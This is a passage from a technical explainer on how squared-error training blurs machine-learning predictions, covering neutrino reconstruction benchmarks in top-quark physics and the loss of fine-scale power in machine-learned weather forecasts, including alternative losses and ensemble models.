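For any model, the mean squared error of a single draw equals the mean squared error of the model's average plus the variance of its draws. The flow's root-mean-square error is 148.2 GeV for a single draw and 82.3 GeV for its average, so the masses it draws typically vary by √(148.2² − 82.3²) ≈ 123 GeV around that average. If the flow were correct, this spread would match the 82 GeV by which the true masses typically differ from the average.

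A few extreme draws could explain this. One draw in a thousand missing by about 2,900 GeV would add enough squared error on its own. The benchmark's repeat runs support this explanation. Baattrup and colleagues trained four versions of the discrete flow that differed only in how they calculated the likelihood. The RMSE for the mass varied by about 9% between versions, while the CRPS, which gives large misses less weight, varied by 0.5%. The true distribution of masses also has a long tail, but a perfect model would still follow the rule, so the flow probably fits the tail badly.

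### What the MMD penalty repaired

The penalty applied only to the histograms of the pair's mass and sideways momentum. These are the chi-squares for all four quantities:

| Chi-square | Solver | Squared-error transformer | Transformer with MMD | Discrete flow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's sideways momentum | 1,450 | 7,189 | 651 | 489 | 2,165 |
| Pair's mass | 4,183 | 19,588 | 6,778 | 815 | 1,569 |
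| Spin variable | 416 | 2,315 | 3,621 | 297 | 266 |
| Angle | 462 | 14,901 | 11,015 | 262 | 224 |

The first two rows are only roughly comparable across methods, because the number of bins differed and the chi-square is unreliable in long tails with few collisions per bin.

The penalty worked best on the sideways momentum, where it cut the chi-square by a factor of 11 and lowered the RMSE from 37.0 to 34.8 GeV. Both could improve because the transformer's original answer, owing to the Jensen gap, wasn't the mean of this quantity. The mass improved by a factor of about three, but the angle improved only slightly and the spin variable got worse. Baattrup and colleagues write that the penalty narrowed the gap to the flows on the spin variable, but in their own figures the gap widened.

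They also tried penalties directly on the angle and the spin variable, with several strengths and settings. The squared error kept falling during training but the penalty hardly changed, and they concluded that the two losses are incompatible when the posterior has several peaks. The failed runs don't establish this, because wrong predictions can satisfy a histogram penalty perfectly, as the rule f(x) = 2√x − 5 does. The runs may show only that such solutions are hard to reach by training.

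The solver, which uses no machine learning, picks one solution instead of averaging. Its histogram is better than the squared-error transformer's for every quantity. The flows' histograms aren't always the best, since the continuous flow's histogram of sideways momentum is worse than the solver's and the penalised transformer's.

### Uncertainty that is too narrow

The two flows had similar CRPS values for the angle but different coverage. The average gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.024 for the discrete flow and 0.089 for the continuous one, whose regions contained the true value less often than stated. Both flows did worse when the pair's sideways momentum was above about 450 GeV, where there were few training examples.

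Baattrup and colleagues suggest that the continuous flow's likelihoods are inaccurate because it approximates them and doesn't train on them. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The conformal check they describe should give roughly the right coverage even with bad likelihoods, and chance alone would again produce a gap of only about 0.01. Either the calculation differed from the description, or the collisions used for the adjustment weren't typical of the rest. The 0.089 is a reason to distrust the continuous flow's stated uncertainty, but not a reliable measure of how wrong it is.

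### Would the results hold for real collisions?

The benchmark used one collision simulator and a simplified model of the detector. Apart from the four versions of the discrete flow, Baattrup and colleagues trained each model once and did not tune it exhaustively. They say such models need tests on more detailed simulations and real collisions before anyone uses them in an experiment. The gap in the angle's chi-square is so large that repeated training is unlikely to reverse it, but the smaller differences between the two flows are less certain.

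Raine and colleagues tested their flow on collisions unlike its training data. A version trained on a second simulator gave nearly the same neutrino histograms on the original collisions, and the precision after unfolding hardly changed. However, both simulations used the same detector model, so the test provides little information about errors in that model.

Another test changed the top quark's mass from 173 GeV, the value in all the training data, to 171 or 175 GeV. The flow's histograms of the reconstructed mass shifted accordingly, but they were separated only about as well as histograms based on the lepton and the jet alone. The reconstructed neutrinos therefore seem to have added little information about the change.

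Flows are already used for related problems. *Non-Classicality in $tW$ system via negativity and geometric quantum discord* (2026) uses ν²-Flows to draw several neutrino solutions for each simulated collision that produces a top quark and a W boson. In *Kinematic Reconstruction of Top-Quark Pairs Using Analytical and Machine-Learning Methods*, Aushev, Spitsyn and colleagues (2026) compare CMS's equation-solving methods with a regression network and a flow. They find that both networks are promising, but that an approximation in the networks' treatment of the neutrino pair limits the resolution. Baattrup and colleagues left open whether a mixture density network could match a flow on a realistic problem, and *Mixture Density Networks for Neutrino Reconstruction at Hadron Colliders* (2026) studies that type of model.

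The benchmark's scores don't measure how precisely a physicist could determine a physical constant or how well they could detect a new particle. The unfolding test by Raine and colleagues comes closer, but it compares their flow only with the traditional methods. A direct test would unfold a squared-error transformer's predictions and a flow's samples for the same collisions, then compare the remaining uncertainties.

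## How does the same collapse appear in weather forecasts?

Weather forecasting predicts effects from causes, so it isn't an inverse problem, but one input still has many possible answers. A machine-learned weather model takes a map of today's weather, x, and predicts the map some days later, z. Measurements never capture today's weather exactly, and small differences grow with time, so many later maps are consistent with the same x. These maps usually form a continuous range instead of two mirror-image answers like +3 and −3. For example, a storm might arrive anywhere along several hundred kilometres of coast. A model trained with squared error predicts the average of these maps, which shows a wide, weak storm unlike any of the possible ones.

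### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will add 10 m/s to the wind in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the storm in the first cell is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is off by 10 m/s in both cells, because it predicts a storm in the first and misses the one in the second. The squared errors then add up to 200, so the average total is 100. A forecast that adds 5 m/s to both cells is always off by 5 m/s in each, so its squared errors add up to only 50.

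Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. A forecast of no storm is wrong in only one cell, so its total squared error is 100, the same as the sharp forecast's average. With four equally likely cells, the sharp forecast averages 150, the no-storm forecast still gets 100, and spreading the storm evenly gives 75.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain that the double penalty has long made it harder to score traditional models, which simulate atmospheric physics. It also rewards blurred forecasts when a network trains on squared error.

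### How much of a wave survives?

The amount of blurring depends on how large a feature is compared with the uncertainty in its position. One can write a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the squared errors at the different wavelengths simply add up. So consider a single wave with amplitude A and wavelength λ. The forecast has amplitude f, and the true wave is a distance d away from where the forecast puts it:

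truth: A · cos(2π(s − d)/λ)

forecast: f · cos(2πs/λ)

Here s is the distance along the map. The shift d corresponds to a phase error φ = 2πd/λ. Averaged over a whole wavelength, the squared error is

½ · (f² + A² − 2fA · cos φ)

Nobody knows d in advance, so the model has to minimise the average over all possible shifts. Only cos φ varies. If its average is c, the expression is lowest at

f = c · A

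The best amplitude is therefore the true amplitude times the average cosine of the phase error. If d follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then c = exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). Here are the results when σ is 50 km:

| Wavelength | Amplitude kept | Power kept |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 km | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 km | 95% | 91% |
| 500 km | 82% | 67% |
| 200 km | 29% | 8% |
| 100 km | 0.7% | 0.005% |

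The last column is the squared amplitude, which is what a power spectrum shows. The same 50 km of uncertainty leaves the large weather systems intact but removes nearly all the fine detail.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, use the same formula to compare forecasting a wave in the wrong place with forecasting no wave. A full-strength wave misplaced by a phase φ has a squared error of A²(1 − cos φ), while leaving the wave out gives ½A². They write that leaving it out becomes better once the position uncertainty exceeds about half a wavelength. But by their formula, leaving it out is better once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. At half a wavelength, the misplaced wave has four times the error of no wave.

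### The missing power in real forecasts

Garg and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. At each wavelength, the power missing from the best squared-error forecast equals the unpredictable variance at that wavelength. This is the law of total variance from earlier, applied to each wavelength.

They then compared ten machine-learned models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using forecasts from 30 start dates. Seven of the models had been trained on squared error. After one day, all ten had roughly the right power in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up. By day 5, the squared-error models had lost more than half of that power at wavelengths of around 500 km, and by day 15 the loss had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km. In the one-wave calculation, half the power disappears when σ reaches 13% of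 the wavelength, which is 66 km for a 500 km wave.

The three other models, which generate random draws, kept their power at short wavelengths. The seven squared-error models lost it despite having very different network designs, which suggests that the loss function is the cause. However, the ten models also differ in their training data and procedures.

In July 2026, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation*, made a more controlled comparison. They simulated two layers of fluid sliding past each other 200 times, with small random disturbances, and trained the same U-Net either on squared error or as a diffusion model. The squared-error version had a lower RMSE, 0.0904 compared with 0.1089, but late in the simulation its power at short wavelengths was far below the true level. Individual diffusion runs stayed close to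 the truth. The average of ten diffusion runs had almost the same spectrum as the squared-error forecast, so the blur comes from averaging and not from the network. (The diffusion model's RMSE was only 20% higher instead of the 41% expected for perfect posterior draws. Its draws may have varied too little, or the other network may not have fully learned the mean.)

Fine detail survives averaging when it is predictable. Mountains and coastlines don't move, so the temperature patterns they cause are in the same place in every possible map. Subich and colleagues found very little smoothing in temperature 2 metres above the ground, which depends strongly on elevation. Winds in the German weather service's machine-learned model, described in *AICON* (2026), vary less than those in the physics-based model ICON at every height shown. The gap is larger at greater heights, where the terrain has less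 influence.

### A loss that separates strength from position

Subich and colleagues kept a single forecast but changed the loss. For each wavelength, let a be the forecast amplitude, b the true amplitude and c the *coherence*, which measures how well the two patterns line up. It is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for unrelated patterns, and for a single wave it is cos φ. Leaving out constant factors, the squared error is

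a² + b² − 2abc = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term on the right penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises poor alignment. But the second term is proportional to a, so a model can reduce its penalty for poor alignment by making the forecast weaker. Subich and colleagues removed this incentive by replacing ab with the larger of a² and b²:

(a − b)² + 2 · max(a², b²) · (1 − c)

For the 200 km wave in the table above, c averages 0.29. With a true amplitude of 1, the two losses are:

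| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

Squared error is lowest for the weak wave, and the modified loss is lowest for the wave with the correct strength.

They used this loss to retune Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. This took about 26 days of computing on one GPU, compared with roughly a year to train a model of similar size from scratch.

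Subich and colleagues measured the result by *effective resolution*, the shortest wavelength that a model represents realistically. They set it at the wavelength where a forecast has lost 25% of the true power. For the original GraphCast's five-day forecasts, this was 1,250 km, although the model's grid points are only about 28 km apart. After retuning, the forecasts no longer had this steady loss. Longer forecasts instead had too much power at wavelengths below about 160 km, so they gave 160 km as the new effective resolution. Garg and colleagues cite this as an eightfold improvement, but the two figures use different criteria. The first is based on missing power and the second on excess power.

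The RMSE hardly changed, but Subich and colleagues measured it on the average of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart. Averaging blurs the fine detail again, so this result doesn't show how the RMSE of a single forecast changed. That RMSE should rise, as it does in the table.

The CRPS of the nine forecasts improved for most variables, partly because of the extra training. For the large-scale flow five days ahead, it fell from 84.3 to 80.5. Retuning with ordinary squared error lowered it to 82.1 and retuning with absolute error to 80.6, although both of those models still made forecasts that were too smooth. The sharp model's CRPS was almost the same as that of the blurred model retuned with absolute error.

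The retuned model works much like the stretching described earlier. In one example from Subich and colleagues, the fine structures in the old and new forecasts are very similar and differ mainly in strength. The forecast is still a single map. For the 100 km wave in the first table, whose position is almost unknown, the modified loss favours a full-strength wave in a nearly arbitrary place.

### Similar RMSE, very different spectra

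In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested nearly the same loss on a global model with grid points about 100 km apart, developed by Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Compared with training on squared error alone, this loss raised the RMSE of the forecasts by only a few percent and brought their power much closer to the truth at wavelengths between about 400 and 4,000 km.

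Such a large change can have little effect on RMSE because short waves contain little of the total variance. Suppose they contain 1% of the variance and are completely unpredictable. Leaving them out adds 1% of the variance to the mean squared error, and including them at full strength in the wrong places adds 2%. The total error hardly changes, while the power at those wavelengths goes from zero to its correct value.

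Dunstan and colleagues also reduced a related error in wind speed. Weather models usually predict the eastward and northward parts of the wind separately, and averaging these parts creates a Jensen gap, as averaging the top quarks' momenta did. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow 30° to the left or right of some direction, averaging the parts gives a wind of only 17.3 m/s. Scoring speed and direction separately brought the predicted speeds closer to the truth, though the model still underestimated the strongest winds.

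In October 2026, Chappell, Arana and colleagues reported a similar comparison on a much finer grid in *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models*. They trained three versions of a regional FastNet that forecasts UK weather on a 1.5 km grid. One used squared error, another used a version of Subich and colleagues' loss, and the third applied the same idea to *wavelets*, short ripples that each cover only part of the map.

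The wavelets address a weakness of ordinary waves, which extend across the whole map. When Chappell and colleagues blurred a temperature map, the wave-based loss spread its corrections over much of the map, while the wavelet loss concentrated them on the features that the blurring had removed, such as those over the Scottish Highlands.

The forecasts for 2023 were checked against 114 weather stations. The squared-error version generally had a slightly lower RMSE than the wavelet version, but the differences in power were much larger. The squared-error version had too little power at short wavelengths, especially in wind speed and rainfall, while the wavelet version was the closest of the three to the true power. The comparison with the wave-based loss isn't entirely equal, because that version still used squared error for the global part of its training.

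Chappell and colleagues also used a score that reduces the double penalty. It treats the grid points around a station, up to an 11 × 11 block, as separate draws and calculates the CRPS of the whole group, so a shower predicted two grid points from its true position still improves the score. The wavelet version generally did better on this score, most clearly for wind. All three versions still underestimated the heaviest rain.

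### Do ensembles avoid the problem?

Meteorologists call a set of possible forecasts an *ensemble* and each forecast in it a *member*. Many recent machine-learned ensembles are trained on the CRPS, calculated separately at each grid point. This prevents a collapse to the average, but the score doesn't measure whether neighbouring points fit together, just as it couldn't be used to detect impossible pairs of positions in the earlier example.

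Suppose the posterior at one grid point is a bell curve with variance 1, of which short waves contribute 0.01. If a model adds another 0.01 of variance at those wavelengths as random noise, it doubles their power, but the expected CRPS at that point rises by only about six parts in a million.

Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield compared twelve versions of a European weather model that differed only in their loss (*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, July 2026). They found that the CRPS, calculated point by point, controlled small-scale variation poorly, and that the energy score, calculated over the whole map, was no better.

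*Scale-aware* losses worked much better. One kind smooths each map by different amounts to separate large features from small ones, then scores each range of sizes separately. Another scores the individual waves. These losses performed fairly similarly, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. Some versions overcorrected, leaving slightly too little fine detail early in the forecast, which suggests the original fault was too much detail, the opposite of what squared error causes. Lang and colleagues call the study preliminary because they used small models and short training runs on a coarse grid.

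The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) already uses a scale-aware loss for its operational machine-learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM, a model that combines physics with machine learning, was also trained partly on the CRPS of individual waves. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), this part of the loss covered only wavelengths longer than about 500 km.

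To check an ensemble's spectrum, one has to calculate it for each member and then average the spectra, not the maps, as *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) does with eight members per model. Garg and colleagues' comparison and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), an October study of tropical cyclones, cover five leading ensemble models:

| Model | Developer | Training | Power at short wavelengths |
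|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | NVIDIA | CRPS at points and on waves | Close to the truth |
| AIFS-ENS | ECMWF | CRPS | Close to the truth at day 5 |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Diffusion | Slightly too low |
| FGN | Google DeepMind | CRPS at points | Too high |
| Atlas | NVIDIA | Diffusion | Too high, and rising with time |

None of the five has the severe loss seen in the squared-error models. The result for FGN is less favourable than in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the model and found that its spectra generally matched the truth. FGN uses the same random numbers for the whole map, which encourages neighbouring points to vary together even though the loss function scores them separately. In the cyclone study, FGN's excess power in the pressure maps was small after 12 hours but grew during the forecast.

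The result also depends on the reference dataset. The cyclone study compared FGN with ECMWF's operational analysis for 2025, which has much more small-scale power than ERA5. A model that matches one will look too smooth or too rough against the other.

### What a power spectrum misses

A power spectrum measures how strong the waves are at each wavelength, but not where they are. Rotating the global weather map 90° west would move a hurricane from Florida to the Pacific without changing the spectrum. Random noise with the right variance at each wavelength would also pass the check, even if it were unrelated to the actual weather.

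Noise has distorted the scores of real models in this way. FastNet's internal grid created false ripples, with a wavelength of about 400 km, that grew during the forecast. Dunstan and colleagues noticed that the spectral error for some variables fell at longer lead times because the ripples partly made up for the power lost to blurring. They suppressed the ripples by also penalising errors in how quickly each quantity changes from place to place.

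Garg and colleagues found a more extreme case in FengWu, one of the squared-error models. Their version of effective resolution is based on the shortest wavelength with at least half the true power, so excess power never counts against a model. By day 15, FengWu was so noisy that it scored a perfect 1. It scored 0.078 out of 1 on a second measure, which penalises both missing and excess power.

Subich and colleagues acknowledge that their retuned model could have matched the variance by adding noise unrelated to the weather, so they also tested it in an ensemble. Reporting coherence alongside power is a more direct check, because such noise has a coherence near zero. Errors in different regions can also cancel in a global spectrum, such as too much detail over calm seas and too little in storms.

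### When is a smooth map good enough?

Forecasters can reasonably reply that many decisions depend on the large-scale pattern, which the average preserves. For example, wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer tropical cyclones. Subich and colleagues found that the original and retuned versions of GraphCast predicted cyclone positions equally well in the summer of 2022. Both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead. However, the original made the hurricane far too weak, so its map would have helped people decide where to prepare but misled them about the wind strength.

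Squared-error models also do well on large-scale patterns. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, three of them kept a useful correlation with the true 500 hPa pattern for about ten days, while most of the ten models lost it between days 7 and 10. But correlation favors squared-error models, because the conditional mean has the highest possible correlation with the truth as well as the lowest expected squared error. GraphCast's developers faced the same issue when they compared it with a physics-based model. According to Subich and colleagues, the developers repeated the comparison with optimal blurring and concluded that smoothing alone didn't explain GraphCast's advantage.

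A smooth machine-learned forecast can also guide the large-scale flow in a physics-based model, which fills in the detail. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends this method from single forecasts to ensembles, pairing each physics-based member with a machine-learned one. Subich and colleagues still consider smoothing a drawback for this use, because a blurred forecast can guide only the wavelengths it has kept.
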